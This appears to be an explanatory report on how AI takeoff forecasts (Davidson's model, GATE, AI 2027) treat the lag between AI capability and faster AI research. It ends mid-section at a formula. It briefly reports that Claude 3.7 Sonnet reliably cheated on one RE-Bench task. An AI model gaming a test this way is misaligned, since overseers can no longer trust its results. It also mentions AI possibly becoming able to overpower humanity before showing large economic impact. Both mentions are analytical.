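# How AI takeoff forecasts treat the delay between AI capability and faster AI research

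## From benchmark score to research speedup, and where delay can enter

An AI takeoff forecast estimates how long AI will take to go from doing a substantial part of human intellectual work to doing it far better than people. Forecasters define the start and end of this period, called takeoff, differently. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures the years from AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, measures from an AI that outdoes the best human programmers to one far better than the best human at every cognitive task. A three-year takeoff in one forecast and a one-year takeoff in another may therefore cover quite different gains in capability.

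Much of the argument concerns AI research itself. AI companies use their own systems to write code and run experiments, and if this speeds up research, the next system arrives sooner and helps more. Forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion when progress keeps accelerating because AI improves its own software, without more computing hardware.

Forecasters can't look up how much faster research will go, so they estimate it from something they can look up, such as a benchmark score, the length of the tasks an AI completes, or the amount of computation used to train it. They then turn the estimated research speed into dates. A laboratory that gets a capable system does not immediately do faster research. The capability-to-speedup lag is the time between an AI being able to do a research task and research going faster because of it.

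### The chain of conversions

The forecasts all follow much the same steps. They go from a measure of AI capability to the share of research tasks that AI can do, then to the speedup of those tasks, the speedup of research as a whole, and finally dates. Some forecasters merge two steps or guess one, but they still need some answer for each step.

Davidson measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, one unit of computation counts as ten. The main alternative is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, such as 80%. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a series of time horizons for coding tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland's later work at the AI Futures Project, the *AI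 Futures Model* (2025), relies on an extrapolation of that series. Converting either measure into a share of research tasks takes a good deal of judgment. In the *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo is unsure whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough for AI to fully automate coding, or whether that would require a horizon of 100 years.

Forecasters often use milestones to link benchmark scores to research speedup. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* is considerably stronger. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times faster than its best coder. Neither milestone requires much research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions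 and experiments and learning from their results. A superhuman AI researcher needs this skill because it must match the best human AI researcher at the whole job. *AI 2027* also required it to be 30 times faster and run in 30 times as many copies, but the AI Futures Project later dropped those requirements.

The definition of a milestone can determine whether a delay falls before or after it. An AI able to replace a company's engineers might exist for a year before the company has reorganised its work enough to do without them. The milestone could be placed at the start of that year or at the end. Davidson counts a task once an organisation could fit AI into it within a year if it tried, so the definition in that forecast already includes some of the delay.

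### Faster coding and faster research

Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI help. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with humans alone. As Kokotajlo and Lifland define it, a multiplier of 5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI help as it would in five weeks without it. The comparison holds training compute nearly fixed in both cases, so a company cannot raise its multiplier by buying chips. The AI Futures Project now calls this multiplier AI software R&D uplift.

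An AI that only codes will usually raise the multiplier by much less than the coding uplift, because research contains a lot besides coding. People wait for experiments to run, argue about the results and decide what to try next. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, puts a figure on this. Suppose coding takes up a share p of research time and becomes s times faster. Everything else takes as long as before, 1 − p, while coding now takes p/s. Research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

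S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 40% of research time and becomes 100 times faster, the overall research speedup S is 1/(0.6 + 0.004), or about 1.66. Making coding ten times faster gives 1.56, and infinitely fast coding would give 1.67.

The law is strict, and there is reason to think it too strict for research. It holds if every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so that extra code is worthless without extra thinking to go with it. Kwa (2026), in a note on productivity at the AI company Anthropic, uses a more general formula from economics. In the notation above it reads

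S = [p · s^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ−1))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, expresses how far more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of the other. At σ = 0 the formula is exactly Amdahl's law. For the same 40% and the same hundredfold speedup, σ = 0.5 gives 2.44, and as σ approaches 1 the result approaches 100^0.4, or about 6.3. So two forecasters who agree entirely about what AI does to coding can differ almost fourfold about what it does to research.

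Kwa has an argument against the strict version. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had been half the job and the other half were a strict bottleneck, researchers could have found a use for at most twice as much code, however cheap it became. They produced eight times as much, so the bottleneck cannot be strict. This works only if the new code is worth about as much as the old, and Kwa concedes that some of it may be wordier, or barely useful, or fun to make. With σ = 1 and coding at half the job, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. That is still not the speed of the company's research and development, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments. On an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Kwa adopts for the purpose,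 one raises the 2.8 to the power 0.55 and gets about 1.77. A single company could thus report 8, 2.8 or 1.8 as its gain from AI, all from the same data. (The modelling is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with it.)

Kokotajlo and Lifland reject Amdahl's law as a ceiling on different grounds. They imagine an AI that can't help implement experiments, which takes half of researchers' time, but is far better than any human at choosing them. By Amdahl's law, research could at most double in speed. Yet if the experiments it chose were ten times as informative, progress would be much more than twice as fast. This seems right, since the law accounts for how long an experiment takes but not how informative it is. But the argument depends on research taste, so it doesn't apply much to an AI that can only code. The same forecasters put the multiplier of a superhuman coder at 5, with coding about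 100 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, that would require coding to fill some 81% of research time. They instead reach 5 by supposing that abundant coding labour would let a company waste less of its computing power and concentrate it where it matters most.

### Bottlenecks and lags

These formulas give the size of the speedup once a laboratory has fully adopted the AI, but not when that happens. The 1.66 figure is the same whether adoption takes a week or three years. Unlike a bottleneck, which limits how large the speedup can ever be, a lag determines when it arrives.

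Forecasters have put far more work into bottlenecks than into delay. Davidson models with some care how tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. But the model has no lag between developing AI and deploying it, or in moving people to other tasks, and Davidson lists both omissions as limitations. Kokotajlo and Lifland begin their estimate for the superhuman coder by supposing that one "existed and were integrated into this process". They split the resulting gain into several factors and give a range for each, but they don't estimate how long the integration would take.

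In a measurement taken at one moment, a bottleneck and a lag can look the same. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that successive AI tools raised the number of code changes by a cumulative 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. Perhaps projects depend on work that AI does not speed up, in which case the gap will last until AI can do that work too. Or perhaps developers have not yet learned to turn the extra code into finished projects, in which case the gap will close even without better AI. A forecaster who mistakes a lag for a bottleneck will set the eventual speedup too low, and one who makes the opposite mistake will predict the speedup too early.

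### Where the time goes

Before a new model is ready for a laboratory's own work, engineers have to connect it to the company's code and computing cluster, decide what it may access, write tests that catch its errors, and often train it further for the job. Scott Alexander writes on the blog Astral Codex Ten that "can automate" in Davidson's forecast means the AI is clever enough in theory, and that actual automation depends on companies fine-tuning it for specific tasks.

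Teams also have to change how they work. Laboratories now run several projects side by side, partly so that one team can use the chips while another writes code. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that if coding takes almost no time, a company will gain by giving all its chips to its most important project for a while, because the next experiment will be ready as soon as the last one ends. But someone has to notice that this arrangement is now better, and the other teams have to give up their chips.

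A further delay comes from moving people to the tasks that remain. Amdahl's law assumes that the time saved on coding goes into everything else. A researcher who does both can easily make this switch. But suppose a laboratory has 100 people, of whom 40 only code and 60 do the rest. When coding becomes 100 times faster, the 60 still work at the same pace, so research goes no faster. Research speeds up by the factor of 1.66 once nearly all of the 40 have moved to the other work and learned to do it as well as the 60 do. Davidson observes that this delay matters most where AI takes over whole jobs. When AI takes over only part of a job, people can carry on with the rest.

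Retraining can add delay between a research result and a more capable AI. The retraining lag is the time a company needs to train a new model that uses a better algorithm, and for the largest models a training run can last months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this wait would keep progress from accelerating. Some improvements avoid the wait, such as prompting an existing model to reason step by step, which Davidson mentions in his full *Takeoff speeds report*. When the AI Futures Project added the need for training to its takeoff model in 2026, the predicted takeoff became somewhat slower.

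How long each of these delays lasts depends partly on how hard the organisation tries to shorten it. The necessary lag is the shortest time in which an organisation could put an AI to use if it made this a priority, and the actual lag is the time it really takes. Caution, regulation, habit and competing projects account for the difference. Davidson does not expect large lags inside AI research, which has fewer regulations and no distrustful customers, and he adds that better AI may bring the actual lag closer to the necessary one. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. These forecasts allow for the necessary lag but exclude most additional delay, so anyone using them to predict an actual date would need to add that delay.

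The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes the takeoff of AI capabilities from the takeoff of AI's impact on the world. If the lag between developing an AI and using it shrinks as AI improves, impact can take off faster than capabilities, even though every effect arrives later than it would without the lag. Suppose the AI that marks the start of takeoff appears in 2030 and takes three years to come into use, while the one that marks the end appears in 2035 and takes three months. The takeoff of capabilities then lasts five years, and the takeoff of impact lasts two and a quarter.

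Research produces the next, more capable AI, so a delay in the research speedup also delays the next gain in capability and the further speedup that gain would bring. Suppose the next milestone needs 24 months of research at human speed, and the present AI gives a progress multiplier of 5. With no lag, the milestone arrives after 24/5 = 4.8 months. With a six-month lag, the company does six months of the work at human speed and the remaining 18 months' worth in 18/5 = 3.6 months, so the milestone takes 9.6 months, twice as long. More generally, if the multiplier is S, a lag of L months delays the milestone by L(1 − 1/S) months, provided the lag ends before the work does. The larger the multiplier a forecaster assumes, the closer this delay is to the full lag. The AI that then arrives needs its own tools and working arrangements before it speeds up research.

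## Two compute-based models: the Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Davidson's 2023 forecast comes from the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation in which AI improves only when developers put more effective compute into the largest training run. Two years later, the research organisation Epoch AI built a similar model, GATE. Both use the amount of computation to calculate the share of tasks that AI can do, and in both the results lead to more computation. They differ in whether AI speeds up AI research. Neither has a variable for the time a laboratory takes to put a new AI to work.

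### From compute to faster research

Davidson splits effective compute into three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Software is how much the algorithms achieve with each operation, compared with the algorithms of 2020. Doubling effective compute improves an AI's capability by the same amount whether the doubling comes from better algorithms, better chips or a bigger budget.

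The model then maps each amount of effective compute to the share of the world's cognitive tasks that AI trained with it could do, weighting tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. Davidson's best guess is that training an AI to do 20% of these tasks would take 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and training one to do all of them would take 10^36. The largest training run when he wrote had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. To automate a task, AI must also run in enough copies to replace everyone who does it. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated email only once it can write more than a billion a day.

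The two thresholds lie four orders of magnitude apart. Davidson calls this distance the effective FLOP gap and thinks anything from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more such jumps might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests one or two. A reviewer whom Davidson consulted accepts the brain comparison only as a loose lower bound. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer argues for taking the largest of several lower bounds instead of averaging them, which would widen the gap and slow takeoff.

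The next step goes from tasks to research speed. Suppose AI takes over a share x of research tasks. The people who did them move to the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work. If AI does just enough on its own tasks to keep pace, research input rises by the same factor. But AI can run in far more copies than there were people, so it will probably do more than keep pace. The human tasks then hold research back, and Davidson puts the greatest possible gain at

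1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number expressing how poorly one task can make up for another. The best guess is ρ = −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks therefore multiplies research input by 1.25 to 1.95, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. The lower figure in each pair is the ceiling that Amdahl's law would set. The upper one follows from the more general formula of the previous section, with an elasticity σ of 2/3 and unlimited AI labour.

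One factor of 1/(1 − x) in these gains comes entirely from people changing tasks. If nobody changes tasks, the range at 50% automation falls from 2–8 to 1–4. An AI that only matches people's pace adds nothing in that case, because it does their work while they stand idle. At 75% automation, not changing tasks reduces the gain by three quarters. Davidson assumes that people move at once, which leaves out a lag that would matter more as automation increases.

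Effective compute does not rise in proportion to research input. In Davidson's fit to past data, each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brings about 1.25 doublings of software, and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts. Software research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI labour cannot fully replace. The resulting gains raise the effective compute of the next training run, so AI can do more tasks and research speeds up again. Davidson also thinks research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. When AI can do 20% of all tasks, it may already do 40% of research tasks, which by the formula multiplies research input by 1.7 to 4.6 before the period counted as takeoff begins.

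Davidson also estimates how long takeoff would last without this loop, as if companies built the AIs but used them only for demonstrations. A rough calculation gives eight years, and the full model, which makes more careful assumptions about investment, gives about 12. When AI contributes to research and the economy, the best guess falls to about five years. Depending on the delay in using AI, the best guess must therefore range from five years with no delay to 12 if the delay outlasts takeoff. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, which gave a lower median of 2.9 years.

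### The delay inside "readily"

Davidson counts a task only if AI can "readily" do it. This means an organisation would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange the work, and could finish within a year if it made this one of its priorities. A task can therefore count towards the milestone even if adopting AI for it necessarily takes up to a year. If adoption has to take longer, the model treats the delay as a lack of capability.

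An AI might be able to run a laboratory's experiments, but only after three years of rebuilding the laboratory's code around it. Under the definition, it can't readily do the task. A later AI that needs six months of such work can, but it takes more compute to train. This counts the extra two and a half years of adoption work as extra training compute. Davidson uses this to argue for a smaller effective FLOP gap. If automating part of a job is awkward in practice, an AI that can readily do 20% of tasks may be close to one that can do them all. Practical difficulty makes takeoff shorter in this forecast because it moves the starting point later. For any given training requirement, it also delays full automation, because AI has less time to help with research along the way.

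That covers lags of more than a year, but the simulation includes no delay for shorter ones. AI starts contributing to research as soon as it can readily do a task and there are chips to run it on. The simulation therefore gives a laboratory the benefit 11 months early if it needs 11 months to adopt an AI, and a year early if it could adopt the AI in two months but takes a year. Davidson does include a delay between hardware research and the production of better chips, because manufacturers may have to upgrade their factories or build new ones.

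Davidson defends the omission by arguing that AI research has few regulations and no distrustful customers. This is a good reason to expect the actual lag to be close to the necessary lag, but it is little help in estimating how long the necessary lag is. Connecting a model to a company's code and writing tests that catch its errors take time even when no regulator has to approve the work.

Davidson also argues that weaker AI probably takes longer to deploy than stronger AI, which pushes towards a faster takeoff. As the previous section showed, this holds when takeoff is measured by AI's impact. It doesn't hold for the research loop, because early AI that takes longer to become useful in the laboratory helps less with building its successors, which then come later.

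The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thinks a smaller effective FLOP gap is a poor substitute for modelling delay. It changes the length of takeoff in the right direction, but the course of events during takeoff may look completely different. For example, progress in a software intelligence explosion can approach infinite speed at a definite date only if the delay between improving the technology and using it shrinks towards zero.

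A small calculation illustrates this. Suppose software starts at level 1 and its yearly growth rate equals its level, so that software twice as good improves twice as fast. Without a lag, its level after t years is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after exactly one year. Now suppose new software takes six months to put to use, so the growth rate depends on the level six months earlier. The level is then about 3.2 after a year and about 10 after 18 months. Growth still accelerates, but the level stays finite at every date because the growth rate in each half-year depends on levels already reached in the previous one. A one-week lag would also keep the level finite, but growth would be much steeper.

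No real technology becomes infinitely good, so the importance of the delay depends on how fast software improves. Davidson's simulations give median software doubling times of 2.4 years at five years before full automation, 1.2 years at two years before, and 0.2 years at one year before. Early on, a one-year lag puts researchers less than half a doubling behind. In the last year it puts them five doublings behind, so they would be working with an AI built on software 32 times less efficient than the newest. The reviewer finds it plausible that the delay shrinks as AI improves, but asked Davidson either to argue for this explicitly or to put the delay into the model.

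### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

These durations all describe the takeoff of AI's capabilities, not its impact on the world. The *Takeoff speeds report* measures impact takeoff in several ways, including the time it takes for yearly growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%. At the median, world output in the simulation is doubling every 2.4 years when full automation is two years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. Davidson says these rates are probably too high because the model has no deployment lags.

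Davidson expects impact takeoff to be slower than capability takeoff, though much of the impact might come suddenly if AI far more capable than humans removes the obstacles to its own use. If the lags are long enough, AI might become able to overpower humanity before it adds even $10 trillion a year to world output, in which case anyone waiting for economic growth as a warning would wait too long.

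The two kinds of takeoff are harder to separate within AI research, because AI's impact on research helps produce the next model. If an AI laboratory takes one year to adopt AI, that delay affects what the next model can do, whereas even a ten-year delay at a hospital hardly affects it.

### The correction by eye

Davidson made two adjustments to the simulated figures, both by eye, for the published personal estimates. The first adds about ten percentage points to the probability that takeoff lasts less than a year, mainly in case AI capabilities jump suddenly. The second generally makes takeoff about 30% longer, to allow for lags in deploying AI in AI research, for moving people to other tasks, and for unmodelled work such as gathering data. The second adjustment covers ordinary testing and gradual release, but not unusual efforts to slow down, such as holding an AI back for more than six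 months out of caution.

| Percentile | All cognitive tasks: simulated | All cognitive tasks: adjusted | Software and hardware research: simulated | Software and hardware research: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

The adjusted median for all tasks is only about a month longer than the simulated one because the two adjustments nearly cancel. Lengthening every simulated takeoff by 30% moves the median from 2.9 to 3.8 years. Giving another tenth of the probability to takeoffs of under a year brings it back to about 3.3, based on interpolation between the published percentiles. Davidson gives round numbers, which may explain why his adjusted median is lower. At the 10th and 20th percentiles, the possibility of a jump outweighs the lags, so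 the adjusted takeoff is shorter than the simulated one. The lags clearly lengthen takeoff only in the slower half of the table.

The formula at the end of the previous section gives a rough check on whether 30% is enough. A single lag of L at the start lengthens takeoff by L(1 − 1/S), where S is the speedup from AI. AI cuts Davidson's best-guess takeoff from 12 years to five, so S is about 2.4 on average, and each year of lag adds about seven months. At the simulated median, 30% is ten months, which would cover a lag of about a year and a half. That allowance looks generous for laboratories that want to use their own AI.

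The same percentage gives odd results in the tails, because the time needed to connect a model to a company's code does not depend on how many years of progress lie between partial and full automation. At the 10th percentile, 30% of 0.8 years is three months, enough for a lag of about five months. At the 90th, the 30% is almost four years, enough for a lag of more than six years. The percentage could be defended if AI helped with its own adoption in a fast takeoff, but the early AIs, which Davidson expects to be slower to deploy, would have to become good enough to do so within months. The calculation also includes only one lag, although each new AI has its own.

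The value of S is uncertain too. In undated slides on the model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, effective compute grows by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year during takeoff, after AI has doubled the pace of progress in algorithms and chips. Without that doubling, it would grow by 0.8. These rates give an S of only 1.6, so a year of lag adds less than five months. How much time a delay adds therefore depends on how much of the progress comes from AI's help with research and how much from larger budgets, which keep growing whether or not the laboratory has adopted its latest model.

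Correcting a central estimate by eye does little harm, because other uncertainties are about as large. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years for the same model, over eight months longer than the 2.9 years in the main report. A correction by eye is not good enough for estimating the chance of a takeoff of under a year. In that case, the lag could take up a large part of the period, and the published figures move in the other direction.

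### GATE: frictions in the economy, none in adoption

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy year by year from 2025 onwards. Each year, a hypothetical planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research to maximize the long-run value of consumption. Epoch AI describes the results as forecasts conditional on the inputs, not as its own view of the future.

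The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), takes the idea of an effective FLOP gap from Davidson and gives the map from compute to automation as a formula. Between a threshold C₀, where automation begins to spread, and the amount T needed for full automation, the share of tasks that AI can do is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

By default, f₀, the share of tasks already automated, is 10%, and T is 10^36.5 FLOP. This puts T about six orders of magnitude above C₀, so each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 15% of tasks. C includes the compute used to run a model as well as to train it. Letting a model run for longer on a problem can make up for a training run about 300 times smaller, though it uses more compute on each problem.

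GATE has no equivalent of Davidson's requirement that AI can "readily" perform a task. A task becomes automatable when C is large enough, and the planner can assign AI to it in the same yearly step if the benefit justifies the computing cost. Rearranging the work takes no time, and a task can qualify however difficult the rearrangement would be. GATE therefore has even less adoption delay than the Full Takeoff Model, although it has more frictions.

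The most elaborate friction makes chips more expensive the faster the planner expands the world's stock of them. With the defaults in *GATE*, expanding the stock by a quarter within a year costs about twice the normal price of the added chips, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price. *GATE* bases these values partly on a study of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The model represents this delay as a higher price, so a planner who cares enough about speed can pay more and have the chips this year, whereas a real company can't have a new factory this year at any price. Ordinary capital has a similar but much milder friction, with a 50% surcharge for doubling the stock in a year.

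Labour is the second friction. By default, people whose tasks AI has taken over move immediately to tasks that it can't yet do. Users can switch to the opposite extreme, in which nobody ever moves. Epoch AI calls neither case realistic and offers them to show how much it matters whether workers can move. A lag, in which people move a year or two late, would fall between the two. Epoch AI has left such intermediate cases for later versions, because the planner would then have to weigh today's allocation of workers against the expected date at which AI takes over each task.

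Neither of these frictions acts on AI research itself. In *GATE*, software improves according to

growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

where S is the efficiency of algorithms, I is the money spent on software research, and θ, φ and λ are constants. (A further term slows growth as algorithms approach their limits.) The share of tasks that AI can do appears nowhere. An AI able to do 90% of a researcher's work speeds up research no more than one able to do 10%, unless it makes the world richer and the planner spends some of the extra wealth on research. By default λ is 0.14, so doubling the budget makes software progress about 10% faster, and multiplying it by 100 makes it 1.9 times as fast. In the Full Takeoff Model, automating half of research tasks at least doubles research input at once.

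GATE thus lacks one of the conversions described in the previous section, from the share of research tasks that AI can do to the speed of research, so it has no AI-driven speedup that a lag could delay. The GATE paper explains that using money as the input avoids tracking human and AI labour separately, and that users who disagree with the default λ can change it. Changing λ could therefore represent automated research indirectly. The default is the product of 0.4, for how much extra researchers add, and 0.35, for how much research labour extra money buys. If laboratories could buy AI researchers as easily as computing time, the second number would be closer to 1. At 1, λ would be 0.4, and a hundredfold increase in budget would make progress 6.3 times as fast. That speedup would still come from the budget and would arrive without delay.

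In his review, *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt thinks GATE shows better than earlier models how AI earns money that then pays for more chip factories. Davidson's model treats investment more crudely, but it includes AI doing research. This makes it more useful than GATE for studying delay in AI research, even though it has no lag.

An optional setting, the "R&D wedge", does affect research. It represents how companies spend too little on research because they gain only part of the benefit of the discoveries they pay for. When it is on, the planner by default underestimates the return on research by a factor of eight. This reduces spending but does not delay results. The effect on progress is smaller than eightfold, because with λ at 0.14, cutting the research budget to an eighth slows software progress by only about a quarter. *GATE* also has no retraining lag, which Forethought covers at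 length in its models. *GATE*'s training run never ends, and each year's computing power adds to it.

### What happens with the frictions on and off

*GATE* reports that the choice between the two extremes for labour typically has "modest implications" for the path of output growth. In the calculation above, research loses half its gain at 50% automation if people stay where they are. The corresponding loss of output in GATE is smaller, about 36%, because output depends on capital as well as labour. In an economy growing by more than 20% a year, that sets output back by about two years. The loss grows as automation proceeds, but disappears when AI can do everything, because people then have no other work to move to. Lost output affects research in GATE only through the budget. If AI research depended directly on where people work, as it does in the Full Takeoff Model, the effect on the dates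 would probably be larger.

However, *GATE* also lists the lack of anything between the two extremes as a limitation of the model, and says this has "material implications" for the predictions because real workers need time to retrain and find new jobs. The two statements are compatible if the long-run path of growth hardly changes but the transition years, which a takeoff forecast is mostly about, look quite different.

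Under the other optional settings, a planner who is unsure how far automation will go invests less, or later, and one who underrates research does less of it. *GATE* describes these effects without estimating their size in years. According to Epoch AI, even with modest returns to research, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. While automation is under way, the economy grows at two to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Epoch AI was surprised by how quickly the model produces explosive growth and by how hard that result is to eliminate.

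Some of that speed is an artefact. With default inputs, the planner immediately puts 20% of the world's output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* could hardly believe another default result, that the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. To grow that much in the model's third year, the economy would have to put AI to use almost as fast as companies can build it. Forecasters who expect adoption to take years, as *AI as Normal Technology* does, would reject this whatever the other inputs. But slower adoption across the economy would slow AI research in GATE only by leaving less money for it.

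### Newer inputs and earlier dates

The dates in both models depend heavily on how much compute full automation needs. Some people already considered Davidson's median of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms high in 2023, and the report includes a second set of simulations with a median of about 10^31. With that lower median, the median year in which AI can readily do all cognitive tasks moves from 2043 to 2034. Takeoff also shortens, from 2.9 to 1.7 years for all tasks and from 4.3 to 3.7 years for software and hardware research.

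Two other inputs have moved in the same direction: the rate of algorithmic progress and the option of letting an AI think for longer instead of training a larger one. Davidson assumed that the algorithms relevant to full automation double in efficiency only every two and a half years, and estimated that a less cautious figure would bring full automation forward by two to five years. *GATE* starts with growth of 70% a year, roughly one doubling a year, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in language models halves every eight months. Longer thinking was switched off in the draft of Davidson's model, and the reviewer pressed for its inclusion. The published version allows for it, which Davidson estimates brings the best-guess date forward by about five years. *GATE* also includes it.

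GATE still takes its default requirement for full automation, 10^36.5 FLOP, from the 2020 estimates that Davidson used, which are based on the human brain and on evolution. It also allows values as low as 10^33 FLOP, which would cut the number of orders of magnitude between the largest training run of early 2025 and full automation by about a third.

Lower requirements bring the forecast dates forward but don't speed up adoption. If a laboratory needs six months to put a new AI to use, that delay is 17% of Davidson's original median takeoff and 29% of the median takeoff with the lower requirement. A 30% correction allows about ten months for lags in the original takeoff but only about six in the shorter one, although the laboratory has the same amount of work to do.

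## AI 2027: speedups assumed at each milestone

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story about OpenBrain, a fictional AI company that gets a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superintelligence by December. It comes with two numerical forecasts. One estimates when the superhuman coder will arrive, and the other estimates how long AI takes from there to become far better than people at every cognitive task. Davidson's model calculates the speed of research from the share of tasks that AI can do. The *AI 2027* forecasts instead directly estimate, for each of a few milestones, how many times faster research goes once the company has an AI that reaches that milestone.

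### Two routes to the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, use two methods to forecast when AI will become a superhuman coder. The first extends METR's trend in time horizons. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, and assumes the horizon doubles every four and a half months. Jurkovic thinks a superhuman coder needs a horizon of a month and a half of working time, which takes ten doublings, or just under four years. Lifland thinks it needs ten years of working time, which takes 16 doublings, or about six years. Both give a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before. They then shorten the forecast further to account for AI's help with research.

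Lifland's ten-year horizon allows for the difference between METR's tasks and real work. An AI that could reliably do six-month projects in a real company would be good enough, but it would need a longer horizon on METR's tasks, because those tasks are tidier than real ones and the people who set the human times were not the best experts. Raising the requirement from six months to ten years adds 19 months to the forecast if every doubling takes four and a half months, but fewer than five if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, because the late doublings are so quick. Under the second assumption, even an infinitely long horizon is only 45 months away. Requiring a longer horizon because real work is messier may therefore hardly change the forecast date.

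The second route, to which Lifland gives much more weight, starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks such as speeding up low-level code or fine-tuning a small language model. Lifland and Jurkovic use five of the seven tasks, leaving out one that a model could succeed at by luck and one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. They count the benchmark as saturated at an average score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could reach in eight hours. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. A curve fitted to past scores, assuming they level off at around 2, reaches 1.5 in 2026. The forecasters treat the curve as a guide and set their own ranges for the date. Lifland's range is September 2025 to January 2031.

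AI 2027 uses RE-Bench as its starting point, a known level of ability from which to count what is still missing. At that point, it expects algorithmic progress to be only 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. As an illustration, it supposes that a researcher becomes 50% more productive but algorithmic progress speeds up by only 15% because computing power is limited.

Seven gaps separate an AI that saturates RE-Bench from a superhuman coder. The table gives the median size of each gap in months of progress at 2024's pace. The last column gives separate estimates from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

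| Gap | What the AI must also be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long software projects, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
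| Specialization | Work on the company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run in 30 times as many copies as there are engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Whatever the forecasters have overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months.

### Looking for adoption among the gaps

The specialization gap comes closest to an adoption delay, because further training on a company's own work is part of putting an AI to use. The forecasters keep this gap small because companies can usually fine-tune a model for a particular use quickly, and Jurkovic allows only 12 days. After this training, the AI is able to work on the company's projects, but the company still has to give it access and hand the work over.

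Two other gaps cover part of adoption before the milestone is reached. One requires the AI to manage without ready-made tests, which people would otherwise have to write. This makes the milestone later and adoption afterwards easier. Davidson's word "readily" has the same effect. The other, the cost gap, covers the period when an AI can do the work but costs too much to use widely. Lifland allows seven months for this delay between ability and use, which falls before the milestone.

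Lifland and Jurkovic say their method is to add up the gaps, shorten the total to reflect AI's help, and then add "other potential slowdowns (e.g. adoption lag)". But they never give the adoption lag a value. The slowdowns they do quantify are slower growth in computing power from 2029 and in the number of human researchers from about 2028. To turn progress into dates, their simulation works out how fast research is going each day and adds that day's progress to the total, with no term for adoption.

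The only adjustment that concerns deployment moves the forecast date earlier. METR's trend comes from public models, but companies have better ones in-house. The forecasters therefore subtract the gap between the two, with a median of 1.2 months and a range from about a week to six months. This is reasonable for forecasting when a superhuman coder first exists inside a company, but it doesn't establish that anyone there has started working differently.

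### Speedups on the way to the coder

AI already helps with research before it can do all the coding, so the simulation needs a progress multiplier for every point on the way. It starts from the present multiplier, m₀, and ends at the multiplier of a superhuman coder, m₁, for which Lifland uses 8.5 here and Jurkovic 5.5. When the AI has crossed a share f of the total gap, the published code sets the multiplier to

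m = m₀ · (m₁/m₀)^f

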